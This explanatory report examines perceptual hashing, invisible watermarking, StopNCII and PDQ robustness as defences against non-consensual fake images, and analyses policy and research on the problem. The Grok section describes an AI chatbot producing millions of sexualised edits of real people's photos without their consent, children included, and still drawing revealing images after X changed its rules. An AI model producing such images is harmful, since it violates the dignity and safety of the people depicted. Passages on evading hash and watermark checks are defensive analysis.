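# Perceptual hashing and invisible watermarking as guards against likeness abuse: how robust they are

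## How a service can recognise a photo it has been asked to refuse

Perceptual hashing and invisible watermarking are techniques for recognising a picture after someone has copied and slightly changed it. A perceptual hash is a short fingerprint of the picture, which a service compares with a list of fingerprints it holds. An invisible watermark is a signal hidden in the pixels before the picture is released, which a detector can read later. Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed one of the oldest perceptual hashes, PhotoDNA, in 2009 to find known images of child sexual abuse. AI companies use watermarks mainly to label pictures made by their own models.

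The same techniques might help a person who fears that someone will turn a photo of them into a fake. Likeness abuse means making or sharing images of a real person without consent. One photo of a face is now enough to make a realistic sexual fake in minutes, according to *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026), a study of how platforms handle victims' reports. Much likeness abuse is intimate image abuse, which means sharing, or threatening to share, intimate images without consent, whether real or faked. US government survey data cited in the study indicate that more than 2.3 million adult American women have had intimate images shared without their consent, but the data do not separate real images from fakes.

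Suppose a woman's only portrait online is the photo on her employer's staff page, and she wants services to refuse it when a stranger uploads it. It becomes a protected photo once she has added its fingerprint to a shared list or watermarked the file. A service then has to recognise the photo when someone uploads it.

### Two kinds of hash

The crudest way is to compare cryptographic hashes. A computer runs a file through a fixed calculation that always produces the same string of digits for the same file. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a technical paper from the British communications regulator Ofcom, explains that changing one pixel produces a completely different string. Two different files therefore hardly ever match. But software often compresses pictures on the way to a service to save bandwidth and storage, as Twenning, Baier and Göbel note in *Using Perceptual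 Hashing for Targeted Content Scanning* (2023), and that alone breaks the match.

A perceptual hash, by contrast, is designed to give similar pictures similar strings. Ofcom's paper describes a simplified version that turns the picture grey, shrinks it and divides it into a five-by-five grid. It then averages the brightness within each square and writes a 1 or a 0 depending on which side of the overall average the square falls. The resulting 25 digits are the hash. Re-saving the portrait slightly changes thousands of pixels, but almost every square stays on the same side of the average, so the new hash differs from the old one by at most a digit or two. Hashes in real use are longer (PDQ, Meta's open-source hash, has 256 digits) and use better arithmetic, but the idea is the same.

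The usual measure of the difference between two hashes is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which they differ. The service picks a matching threshold, the largest distance that still counts as a match, and flags any upload whose hash is within that distance of a stored hash.

Both kinds of hash need a hash list, and the portrait's hash has to be on it before the stranger's upload arrives. The woman can still list a photo that has been online for ten years, but she needs a copy of the file. With StopNCII.org, a service for people who fear intimate image abuse, she makes the hash on her own device and only the hash leaves it, according to SWGfL, the British charity that runs the service.

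SWGfL adds that this also works for AI-generated images, provided the person has the file. Engadget's *Google will upgrade its revenge porn defenses* reported instead that StopNCII does not work for them. SWGfL is surely right about the mechanism, since the calculation uses pixels in the same way whether they came from a camera or an AI model. In practice, though, the victim of a fake may never get the file.

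### A mark in the pixels

The third way is to mark the picture in advance with an invisible watermark. An encoder hides a string of bits in the picture through tiny changes to its pixels, and a detector later tries to read the string back. *A Transfer Attack to Image Watermarks* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that flags a picture if the share of bits matching the expected string, called the bit accuracy, is above a threshold. Guessing gets about 50% of the bits right, so the threshold has to be well above that. For a 30-bit mark and a tolerance of one wrongly flagged picture in 10,000, the paper gives a threshold of about 83%.

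If an unmarked picture gave random bits, 26 or more of the 30 would come out right about three times in 100,000. The detector also flags pictures where nearly every bit comes out wrong, which doubles the rate to six in 100,000, still within the tolerance. Google's SynthID is the most widely used invisible watermark. In the paper on it, *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) warn, however, that individual bits usually do not behave like fair coin flips. They set their thresholds from a held-out sample of marked and unmarked pictures instead.

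They also describe a trade-off in which a mark that survives more editing or carries more bits has to change the pixels more, which eventually makes it visible.

Watermarking can help the woman with the portrait only if she marks the photo before publication, because she cannot add the mark to copies already in circulation. Every service that should refuse the photo must also run the detector that matches her encoder. SynthID's encoder marks AI output, so marking real photos for refusal would be a new use of the technology.

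Hashing and watermarking are both hard to upgrade once they are in use. Nobody can upgrade the watermark in a file that has already spread. Ofcom knows of no way to move a hash list to a better hash function without the original pictures, which services like StopNCII deliberately never collect.

Neither method will catch a different photo of the same woman. A friend's snapshot of her has a different pattern of light and dark, so its hash is very different from the portrait's, and it carries no watermark because nobody put one in. In Ofcom's example, two very different pictures of one hamburger should not match, while two similar pictures of different hamburgers might. Finding the woman in any picture would take face recognition.

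### Posting and editing are separate doors

A sharing service is one where people post images for others to see. At an editing service, AI alters an image that the user uploads. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, make a similar cut in their map of the technology behind AI-made intimate images, with the tools of creation in one group and the channels of distribution in another. (Some companies run both, and a check on one side of such a company still does not cover the other.)

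Editing services and sharing services need different lists of pictures to refuse. An editing service should refuse the original portrait, because that is what the abuser uploads. A sharing service should refuse the fake, which does not exist until someone has made it. The portrait is harmless there, and blocking it would mostly inconvenience the woman it shows and her employer. If every social network checks uploads against a list of known fakes, a man can still save the portrait from the staff page and feed it to an undressing app, and the new fake will be on nobody's list. If the app refuses the portrait, fakes made earlier or with other tools can still circulate.

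Editing services already check images on upload. Park (2024), a policy head at OpenAI, told two US senators that the company applies the hash filter of Take It Down to all image uploads, except those of customers who meet strict conditions for exemption. Take It Down is a programme of the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children for intimate images of people under 18. Adobe checks images uploaded to its servers against databases of known child abuse material. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* describes the same kind of matching. It also describes using a classifier, a model that estimates what a picture shows and so needs no list, to find new abuse material. The lists cover images of children, so they would not include a clothed portrait of an adult.

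Photoshop provides an old precedent for an editing tool refusing innocent pictures. It will not open detailed images of banknotes because it contains detection software that a group of central banks commissioned, according to Adobe's *Photoshop and CDS*. The banks had the standing to ask for this and only a small set of designs to protect, advantages that a private person trying to protect a staff photo lacks.

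### What moving the threshold does

Recall is the share of copies that a check catches. Precision is the share of flagged pictures that are copies. A false match is an unrelated picture that the check treats as listed or watermarked.

In a made-up case with a 64-digit hash, six uploads are copies of the woman's portrait: a re-saved copy at distance 2 from the listed hash, a resized copy at 4, a screenshot at 9, a light crop at 14, a captioned copy at 17 and a heavy crop at 27. Four other uploads are unrelated to her portrait. One is a colleague's portrait against the same studio backdrop, at distance 12, and the rest are at 19, 22 and 30.

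| Matching threshold | Copies caught | False matches | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 of 6 | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 18 | 5 of 6 | 1 | 83% | 83% |
| 28 | 6 of 6 | 3 | 100% | 67% |

No threshold classifies every picture correctly here, because the colleague's portrait lies closer to the listed hash than two of the crops do. The example also overstates precision, because unrelated pictures far outnumber copies on a real service, and even a tiny rate of false matches can produce more false matches than true ones.

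*Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight learned hashes, which are hashes that a neural network computes. In an extreme case, one of them recognised every compressed, cropped or rotated copy in the tests, but its perfect recall was useless because it also matched every pair of unrelated pictures.

Where to set the threshold depends on which error does more harm. Photoshop's banknote check appears to favour misses over false matches. *Software Detection of Currency*, an outside examination of the software, could not produce a single false match, and reports a statement from Adobe that earlier versions had produced them. For Adobe, locking a designer out of an ordinary file is worse than letting one scanned banknote through. For intimate images, a miss may be the worse error, and Ofcom's *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image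 abuse* allows for services that set their matching to favour recall, treating that choice as one factor in how many matches a person should review. The British *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* call only for "an appropriate balance" between precision and recall.

Watermark detectors face the same choice, but engineers call recall the true positive rate, and they call the share of unmarked pictures that the detector flags the false positive rate. According to Gowal and colleagues, watermarks tend to miss marked pictures, while stored fingerprints tend to produce false matches. False matches become more common as the list of fingerprints grows, since an innocent picture has more entries it might resemble. The two methods therefore complement each other, and Gowal and colleagues suggest requiring both a valid mark and a stored fingerprint where someone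 might fake the mark.

### Four kinds of opponent

How well any of this holds up depends on who is on the other side, and the opponents form a rough ladder.

The least determined person re-saves, crops or screenshots the portrait without thinking about any check. Perceptual hashes are good at recognising such copies. Ofcom says they excel at handling everyday changes such as format conversion, slight loss of quality or a small added logo. In tests by Sun and colleagues, none of the eight hashes failed to match more than 0.8% of copies after ordinary transformations. Watermark engineers also design for these changes. Gowal and colleagues chose thirty everyday changes, from rotation to photo filters and overlaid text, partly because any phone or social media app offers them.

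One step up is someone who knows about the check and perturbs the picture on purpose, changing pixels so that it looks the same to people but no longer matches. This is evasion, and its success depends heavily on access. In a white-box attack the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the hash function or the watermark detector. A black-box attacker can only query it, by submitting pictures and seeing what comes back. In a no-box attack there is no access at all, and the attacker has to practise on a substitute and hope that the result carries over. (Some researchers, Sun and colleagues among them, count such substitutes as black-box.)

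In tests by Sun and colleagues, white-box attackers evaded the undefended hashes 98.6% of the time and black-box attackers 20.6%, averaged over the eight hashes and three attack strengths. The black-box rate ranged from zero to 73%, depending on the hash, and the strongest attacks visibly damaged the picture.

A service partly decides how much access an attacker has to its matching system. A check that runs on the company's servers exposes little, whereas one that runs on the user's phone may give an attacker access to both the hash function and the list, as Twenning and colleagues point out. Even a server reveals something if it tells the uploader at once that it has refused a file, because the uploader can treat the refusal as the result of a query. Ofcom notes that public scrutiny of a hash function could reduce its natural errors, but that the same openness helps attackers. Access matters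 just as much to someone who wants an innocent picture to match and get its owner into trouble.

A watermark may not survive a regeneration attack, in which a generative model redraws the picture as a near-identical new image. Ordinary AI editing can also damage the mark, without any intent to evade detection. *Are Watermarked Images Editable?* (2026) tested several watermarks against text-guided editing and found bit accuracy between 0.57 and 0.84 afterwards, where 0.5 is guessing. The 30-bit detector described above would miss nearly everything in that range, though longer marks can work with lower thresholds. A modified editing process, SafeMark, kept accuracy at 0.92 to 0.99, but only operators of editing services who want to preserve the mark would install it. A perceptual hash mostly records layout, so it may do better against a redraw that keeps the layout and worse against one that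 moves things around.

Redrawing the woman's portrait matters most when it happens before the upload. An editing service that checks uploads can check the original, with its mark, before its own model changes it. But if an abuser has already passed the photo through another tool, the service receives a redrawn copy, which may no longer carry the mark.

The last kind of abuser has no check to evade, because he uses a service that never checks. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) examined Hugging Face, the leading site for sharing open AI models, where users can also run them in small hosted apps. AI Forensics gave an AI-generated picture of a person to the models behind the most prominent image-editing apps and asked each for an undressed version. Seven of the nine models returned one. Only 3% of the apps audited showed any sign of moderating their output. Someone who downloads such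 a model and runs it at home doesn't upload the portrait to any service, so no list or detector can check it.

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images after a complaint. Harlan and colleagues find it unclear what, if anything, the Act requires of companies that build AI image tools but do not host what users make with them.

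## The Grok editing episode: photos that were on no list

In late December 2025 the social network X put an edit button on the pictures its users post, according to PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025). The button let users alter other people's photos without uploading anything. They could already do this by replying to a post and asking the chatbot Grok, which has its own account on X, for an altered picture, which it posted publicly in the thread. X and Grok both belonged to Elon Musk's company xAI at the time. People who posted photos had no setting to block such edits, according to Roboin's *How to prevent your images from being edited with Grok* (2025).

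On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and requests surged. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 images from Grok's account in the nine days before that post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days starting with it.

### How many were sexual

The Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online abuse, made separate estimates. For the Times, Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to find pictures of women and one to judge whether they were sexual, and then checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexual images of women.

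CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images and counted a picture as sexual if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or coated in fluid meant to look sexual. Of the sample, 12,995 images, or 65%, met that definition, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applying that share to an estimated 4.6 million images over eleven days gives about 3 million. CCDH's figure is probably higher mainly because it includes men and children and covers two more days.

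The sample also included 101 sexualised images of children, which CCDH scaled up to more than 23,000. The random error on a count of 101 is about a fifth either way, so the sample is consistent with a total anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes these as at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. That goes further than the estimate, because CCDH's category includes swimwear, which many legal definitions would exclude.

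Smaller counts give some check on the totals. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour over one day in early January. The Times estimate works out at roughly 8,300 an hour, which is fairly close. The detection company Copyleaks had put the rate at only about one a minute on 31 December, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*, but it called that figure conservative and had looked only at the images it could observe on the first day.

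None of these counts measured consent, and some people were asking Grok to alter pictures of themselves. The best evidence on whose photos Grok altered comes from *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), which collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok and 20,000 images Grok generated in the week to 1 January. Replies made up 95.3% of the mentions, and in 97.5% of those replies the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. These shares cover every kind of request, and at least a quarter of requests were for images. Public figures appeared in only 6% of the images. Bouchaud concludes that most of the rest probably showed ordinary users or minor influencers, although the AI model that identified people could have missed lesser-known faces.

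The photos were often innocent. Teenagers posted pictures of themselves and asked Grok for harmless edits, such as one showing them as a ballerina, and men in the replies then asked for sexual versions. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* mentions a child's "before-school selfie" that Grok edited to show the child in a bikini.

### What X changed, and who went after it

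On 8 January, X limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying users, though AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) gives the date as the 9th. The number of images then fell sharply, and the share made by verified users rose from 22% to nearly all. Jay Jones, Virginia's attorney general, later argued that the change merely made the abuse profitable.

About a week later, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing, even for paying users. The company also said it would block such images on X in countries where they are illegal, according to the broadcaster DW. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still drew women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

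AI Forensics found people in minimal attire in about half of the images it sampled from the end of December, but in fewer than 10% of those from 13 and 14 January. X announced its new rule on 15 January, so some of the drop must have come from filters it had already switched on or from the change in who could use the tool.

These limits did not cover Grok's own app and website, where AI Forensics could still make sexualised images of people on 20 January. In June, International Business Times UK reported that explicit fakes were still on the platform (*Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, 2026).

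Regulators moved quickly at first. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, Ofcom on the 12th and California's attorney general on the 14th, while Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok. The European Commission ordered X to keep its Grok documents until the end of 2026. It also opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. That investigation was still undecided on 3 December 2026. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, although she reads the law as requiring it.

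xAI and the people suing it disagree about who is responsible. In July the company sued a South Carolina man, accusing him of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). It was xAI's first such suit, and the company was also defending itself against claims that it was at fault. In November several plaintiffs alleged that Grok had made naked images from photos taken of them as children (Hutchinson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*).

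Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November under their consumer protection laws. Virginia accuses the companies of leaving out safeguards that most large AI developers use, instructing Grok to "assume good intent", and misleading the public in January about what they had fixed (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). It is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation. The company replied that it had acted promptly to tighten protections and that it reports people who try to break them.

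### Which checks could have fired

X already used hash matching. According to AI Forensics, the company's risk report to the EU lists matching against known child abuse material and a connection to StopNCII. Suppose the woman from the staff page had posted her own portrait on X that December.

1. She uploads the portrait, and X compares it with its lists. Nothing matches, and she could not have listed it beforehand, because StopNCII accepts only intimate images.

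2. A stranger replies and asks Grok to undress her. Nobody uploads a file at this point, so a check tied to uploads does not run. A check at the moment X hands the photo to Grok would also have found nothing, with the portrait on no list and no mark in its pixels.

3. Grok draws the new picture. It is seconds old, so its hash is on no list of known fakes. The hash may well be close to the portrait's, because a change of clothes leaves the face, pose and background mostly in place. But that similarity would only tell X that Grok had edited the portrait, which is equally true of a harmless edit.

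4. Grok posts the picture. If it carried a watermark for AI output, a detector could fire here, but it would tell X only that an AI had made the picture. X knew that already.

5. The woman finds the fake in the thread. Now she has a file she can hash, and services that use the list can refuse later uploads of it, provided the list counts a bikini picture as intimate. When a second stranger makes the same request, Grok draws a different picture with a different hash.

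A hash list helps only at the last step, and by then the fake has been public. Removal was also slow. Engadget reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on 15 January, and that images stayed reachable at their direct URLs after X had removed the posts.

A check that uses no list could have worked at the second and third steps. As AI Forensics points out, users did not have to disguise what they wanted, so a filter on the wording of requests would have caught a great deal. A classifier could have examined each finished picture before Grok posted it. X's January rule also uses no list, since it blocks a kind of edit regardless of who is in the photo. Such filters can misjudge a request or a picture, but they protect people who have never heard of hash lists, which probably includes nearly everyone whose photo Grok altered.

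### Ways to refuse an edit in advance

The simplest way for people to try to refuse edits in advance is a setting. X added one to its iPhone app in March 2026, labelled "block modifications by Grok". Weatherbed (2026), in *X says you can block Grok from editing your photos*, tested it for The Verge. It stopped even paying users from editing the photo by tagging Grok in a reply, but they could still edit it in the Grok app. The switch did not appear in the web version of X or on older posts, and a copy that Weatherbed saved and posted again was not protected. Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos* (2026) calls the switch a "token gesture".

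X attached the refusal of edits to a post, so the refusal is lost when someone copies the picture. X could instead store a perceptual hash of every photo whose owner flips the switch and apply the refusal to new uploads that match. It could also embed the refusal in the pixels as an invisible watermark. X would not have needed anyone else's agreement, because one company ran both the network and the editing tool.

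Meta tried a setting with the opposite default. On 7 July 2026 it launched an image generator that let people use someone's likeness by mentioning their public Instagram account. Account holders had to turn permission off themselves, in a menu that NBC Palm Springs' *How to Stop Instagram AI From Using Your Photos* (2026) explained to readers. Critics said the company should have asked first, and Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) presents that dispute as central to the use of faces in AI. Meta withdrew the feature after three days, conceding in an update to *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) that it had "missed the mark". The setting governed mentions of an account, but the tool still accepts existing photos, so a stranger can save a picture from Instagram and try to edit it there.

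Marks in a file's metadata stay with the picture for at least part of its journey, but a screenshot does not copy them. Content Credentials, a standard for signed records attached to image files, has included an entry that lets an owner forbid AI systems from taking the picture as input, which amounts to "do not edit". The better-known "do not train" marks are meant for companies that collect pictures to build models, so they don't cover a stranger's one-off edit, which involves no training. PetaPixel notes that Glaze and Nightshade, which alter pictures to spoil AI training, do nothing against Grok's edits for much the same reason. Editing services have to choose to read metadata marks, and it is doubtful that any large one refuses pictures because of them today.

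A "do not edit" watermark would have a better chance of surviving a screenshot. But someone able to forge it could block edits to other people's pictures, and editing services probably don't currently read watermarks added by private individuals.

A registry of ordinary portraits would suit perceptual hashing best. The woman would list her staff photo, and editing services would refuse it on upload. OpenAI checks uploads against the Take It Down list, so the lookup is practical. Deciding who may list a photo is harder. Her employer and the photographer both have some claim to the portrait, and she may want to retouch it herself. A politician could list a press photo to stop satirists from using it. If the registry keeps only hashes, there is no picture to examine when settling these questions.

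The company Spawning runs a registry that artists use to keep their work out of AI training, and Stability AI agreed to respect it for one of its image models. A model developer can check such a registry once, while gathering data, but an editing service would have to check it at every upload. No such registry for portraits is in general use.

Bills on likeness rights mostly address the fakes themselves. The 2025 text of the NO FAKES Act, a US bill on digital replicas of people's faces and voices, would require hosting services to fingerprint a replica after a complaint and keep copies of it off their platforms. The bill does not require an editing service to refuse the portrait used to make the fake.

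Face matching looks for the person, so it could catch the friend's snapshot that a hash of the portrait misses. YouTube began offering creators a version in late 2025. A creator supplies an identity document and a short selfie video, and YouTube shows them any matches it finds in other people's uploads. It checks finished videos, and editing services do not appear to do anything similar for private people who want to keep their photos from being altered.

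To find the few people who had registered, an editing service would have to measure every face in every upload, including those of people who had never agreed to it. EU data protection law gives special protection to biometric data used to identify someone, and people cannot replace their faces after a leak. Lookalikes would cause false matches, and a registered friend in the background could block edits to a holiday photo. X's January rule avoids these problems because the service can refuse to undress people in photos without identifying them.

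### Services that run no check

All of these measures depend on an operator who wants to refuse, and "nudify" services sell the edit that X banned. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) identified 181 websites that turn an uploaded photo of a real person into a nude image or video. Together they had more than 40 million unique visitors a month, 9 million of them at the largest site. Most offered a few free images and then charged, sometimes as little as $1 a picture. Of the 163 that seemed reachable from Britain, two checked that users were adults.

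The visitor figure only roughly indicates the amount of abuse. The researchers included general tools for editing photos, swapping faces and changing clothes if these lacked safeguards, so some visitors had innocent purposes. But the researchers searched only the open web, and they expect the full number of tools to be much larger.

Much of the traffic to nudify websites comes through mainstream companies. Social networks sent more than 5.7 million visits, including 1.82 million from YouTube and 1.3 million from X. Apple's and Google's app stores also listed nudify apps. Harlan and colleagues cite a 2026 Tech Transparency Project study, which found that the apps turning up in store searches had 483 million downloads and more than $122 million in lifetime revenue. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found such apps easily in March 2026, but by June the same searches no longer returned them.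 Its researchers also traced the websites to a small number of connected operators using shared hosting. Stores and hosting companies can therefore cut off services that would never check images against a hash list. The EU has also banned AI nudification tools themselves, effective in the first week of December 2026.

Downloadable models are harder to control because people can run them at home. Harlan and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found nearly 35,000 public model variants for making deepfakes, 96% of them adapted to target and undress women. Many such variants use low-rank adaptation, which trains a general image model to draw a particular person from a few photos. The adapted model draws new pictures that copy none of those photos, so a hash of the person's portrait would not match them.

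## StopNCII and the PDQ hash: crops, screenshots and re-saved copies

The woman whose staff photo a stranger gave to Grok can use StopNCII once she has saved the fake from the thread. According to the service's home page, *Stop Non-Consensual Intimate Image Abuse*, she must be an adult now, must have been an adult in the picture, and must appear in it nude, semi-nude or in a sexual act. Nobody else can submit the picture for her.

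### From her phone to the platforms

She selects the file, and her browser computes the hash on the phone and sends it to StopNCII. She gets a case number and a PIN, which *How StopNCII.org Works* tells users to write down because nobody can recover them. StopNCII has no name or account to check a forgotten PIN against. Its *FAQ* says the service keeps IP addresses in its logs for up to 30 days, and an email address for three days if she gives one to receive her case number. The hash will still work if she deletes the fake from her phone afterwards.

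StopNCII adds the hash to its bank and shares it with the participating companies, including any that join later. Companies connect to the bank through a cloud service designed for millions of requests a day, according to SWGfL's *The Future of NCII Prevention in a Changing Global Landscape*. They compare the hash with those of the pictures people upload. When a picture matches, the company reviews it and removes it if it breaks the company's policy on intimate images. Two companies that define "intimate" differently could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same fake picture of someone in a bikini.

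The woman can check a dashboard to see whether a company has blocked the picture, though updates may take three to five days. She can withdraw the case, but only as a whole, and a company that already knows about the picture may keep enforcing its policy. The list does not block the picture in encrypted messages, which the companies cannot read, or on sites that have not joined.

In November 2025, StopNCII was protecting 2 million images, 97% more than a year earlier, and had supported more than 785,000 cases, according to UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025). That is about two and a half images per case. These totals, which SWGfL gave for the service's fourth anniversary, appear to be the most recent. The announcement names the social network Bluesky, F2F.com and SafetyKit as new partners but doesn't give a total number of partners.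 SWGfL reports 111 partners elsewhere, but that figure counts charities that support victims, so it doesn't show how many platforms check the list.

SWGfL does not seem to publish how many uploads have matched a hash or how many pictures companies have removed as a result, though it presumably could, since the dashboard already reports blocked pictures case by case. The home page's figures of more than 300,000 removed images and a removal rate above 90% are for the Revenge Porn Helpline, the SWGfL service that runs StopNCII, and do not count hash matches. Without a match count, outsiders cannot tell whether 2 million hashes stop many uploads or few.

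The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that keeps a list of child sexual abuse material, publishes figures for a comparable service. It began testing this hash-checking service for smaller companies in July 2025. According to IWF's *How We Work With Companies*, the service had processed more than 12.5 million files by the end of the year and found over 16,000 confirmed matches, which works out at roughly one file in 780.

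### How PDQ makes 256 bits out of a picture

For photos StopNCII uses PDQ and PhotoDNA. Meta published PDQ's code, so anyone can examine how it works. It has four steps.

1. The software drops the colour, blurs the picture slightly and squeezes all of it, whatever its shape, into a grid of 64 by 64 brightness values.

2. A discrete cosine transform rewrites the grid as a sum of wave patterns. The broadest patterns are gentle changes from light on one side to dark on the other. Finer ones have more stripes, running across the picture, down it or both. Each pattern gets a weight, which is positive if the picture tends to be light where the pattern is light and negative if it tends to be dark there.

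3. The software keeps the weights of 256 broad patterns, sixteen levels of fineness in each direction, and throws away the rest.

4. It finds the median of those weights and writes a 1 for every weight above it and a 0 for every other.

The median is usually close to zero, so each bit mostly records whether a weight is positive or negative. PDQ also gives each picture a quality score, which lets a service ignore nearly blank pictures, whose hashes are unreliable.

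Meta recommends treating two PDQ hashes as a match when their Hamming distance is 31 or less, which allows 12% of the 256 bits to change. The hashes of unrelated pictures should agree on about half their bits, so the distance should be close to 128. McKeown and Buchanan (2023), in *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, checked this on about 50 million pairs of Flickr photos. The average distance was 128 and the standard deviation 8, almost exactly what coin tosses would give.

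The closest of those 50 million pairs differed in only 10 bits. McKeown and Buchanan had removed only files that were identical byte for byte, so that pair was probably two versions of one photo or two shots of the same scene. Such lookalikes, more than chance, are the reason for caution about raising the threshold above 31. If the bits of each hash were as random as coin tosses, the threshold could be far higher without causing many false matches.

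A threshold of 31 also makes searching fast. A computer can cut each hash into 16 blocks of 16 bits. If two hashes differ in at most 31 bits, at least one pair of corresponding blocks differs in no more than one bit, because two or more differences in every pair would total at least 32. The computer can therefore look up a few hundred near-identical blocks and skip most of the list. This probably influenced the choice of 31.

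### What re-saving, cropping and framing do to it

McKeown and Buchanan also made seven altered versions of 250,000 photos and measured how much each version's hash differed from the original's. The results are dated, but they cover PDQ and Apple's NeuralHash, which uses a neural network to produce a 96-bit hash, in the same test. The test also included pHash, the older 64-bit method that PDQ grew out of. The table gives the average share of bits that changed.

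| Change to the photo | PDQ | pHash | NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved again at low JPEG quality | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Enlarged by half | 2.4% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Reduced to a 96-pixel thumbnail | 7.2% | 2.5% | 8.1% |
| Small logo and text in a corner | 10.3% | 12.3% | 5.5% |
| 5% cropped from each edge | 32.6% | 16.9% | 6.1% |
| 30-pixel black border added | 39.5% | 26.6% | 7.6% |
| Mirrored | 49.8% | 49.0% | 28.2% |
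| Unrelated photo | 50.0% | 49.0% | 49.7% |

At PDQ's 12% threshold, a service would recognise nearly every re-saved or enlarged copy. The average copy with a logo is just inside the threshold, but the spread is wide enough that a fair number would be outside it. The service would miss nearly all the cropped copies, although they had lost only a twentieth of the picture at each edge, which a person would hardly notice. It would also miss nearly all the bordered copies, which had lost none of the picture.

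Re-saving an image barely changes its PDQ hash because JPEG compression mainly removes fine detail, which PDQ discards before it computes the bits. A larger or smaller copy is scaled to the same 64-by-64 grid. Cropping leaves the remaining detail intact but moves it, because the software stretches the cropped picture to fill the grid. An object near the left edge moves outwards by about 5% of the picture's width. The stripes in PDQ's finest patterns are only about 6% wide, so a bright patch can move from a light stripe to a dark one, which changes the sign of that pattern's weight. An added border has a similar effect because it pushes everything inwards.

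The pHash results fit this explanation. pHash keeps only eight stripe widths in each direction, so its narrowest stripes are about twice as wide as PDQ's, and the same crop changed about half as large a share of its bits.

Mirroring an image keeps the weights of patterns that are symmetrical from left to right and changes the sign of the others. This flips half the bits in the hash, so by plain Hamming distance the mirrored copy is as far from the original as an unrelated photo.

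McKeown (2025), in *Beyond Hamming Distance*, separated losing content from moving it. He gave each combination of hash and change a score for how well distances told true copies from unrelated pictures, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. With PDQ, a white border painted over the outer tenth of the picture scored 1.000, and so did pasting a different image over the top-left quarter. In both cases the rest of the photo stayed where it was. Cropping a quarter off the left and top scored 0.527, and rotating the picture by 15 degrees scored 0.502. (A perfect score means that some threshold separates the two groups, and not necessarily that 31 does.)

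NeuralHash had nearly the opposite weaknesses. It scored 0.996 on the crop and 0.988 on the rotation, but only 0.844 on the pasted image, its worst result. Its network apparently depends less on where things are in the picture and more on what they are.

In October 2026, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni published a larger test in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*. They made a list of about 99,000 product photos, altered 2,000 of them in 35 ways, and searched the list for a match to each altered copy. They set each method's threshold using pictures that were not on the list, allowing about one false match in ten million comparisons. PDQ recognised 49.5% of the altered copies.

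That average depends heavily on the mix of changes. All the methods recognised compressed, resized and recoloured copies almost perfectly, but PDQ never ranked the right original first after a 15-degree rotation or a central crop that kept 70% of each side, even with no distance threshold. After the lighter crop in the 2023 test, the original would often still be the nearest entry on a list, at a distance of about 83, compared with about 128 for unrelated photos. A service with a threshold of 31 would still miss the match.

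Product photos mostly show one object on a plain background, so the percentages could differ for photos of people. The divide itself should remain, because it follows from the arithmetic. It also limits what two reassuring results show about PDQ. The hashes that held up so well against ordinary transformations in the tests by Sun and colleagues were learned, unlike PDQ. Ofcom's praise for perceptual hashing concerned milder changes, which PDQ does handle.

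PDQ should match a screenshot that captures only the picture, because the result is a resized and re-saved copy. If the screenshot also includes the app's buttons and the text of a post, the picture is only a region of a larger image. Kazempourradi and colleagues imitated this by placing photos in a screenshot template. The conventional hashes matched none of them, and the best learned method matched 18%.

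StopNCII advises people who have only a screenshot of their own picture to remove anything around the image without cropping the image itself. This improves the hash that goes on the list, but it cannot help when an abuser uploads a screenshot with other material around the picture. The service also warns that it may miss cropped, filtered or clipped copies and that people must hash those separately. Judging by the 2026 results, the warning about crops is accurate, but the one about filters is probably too pessimistic, at least for changes of brightness and colour.

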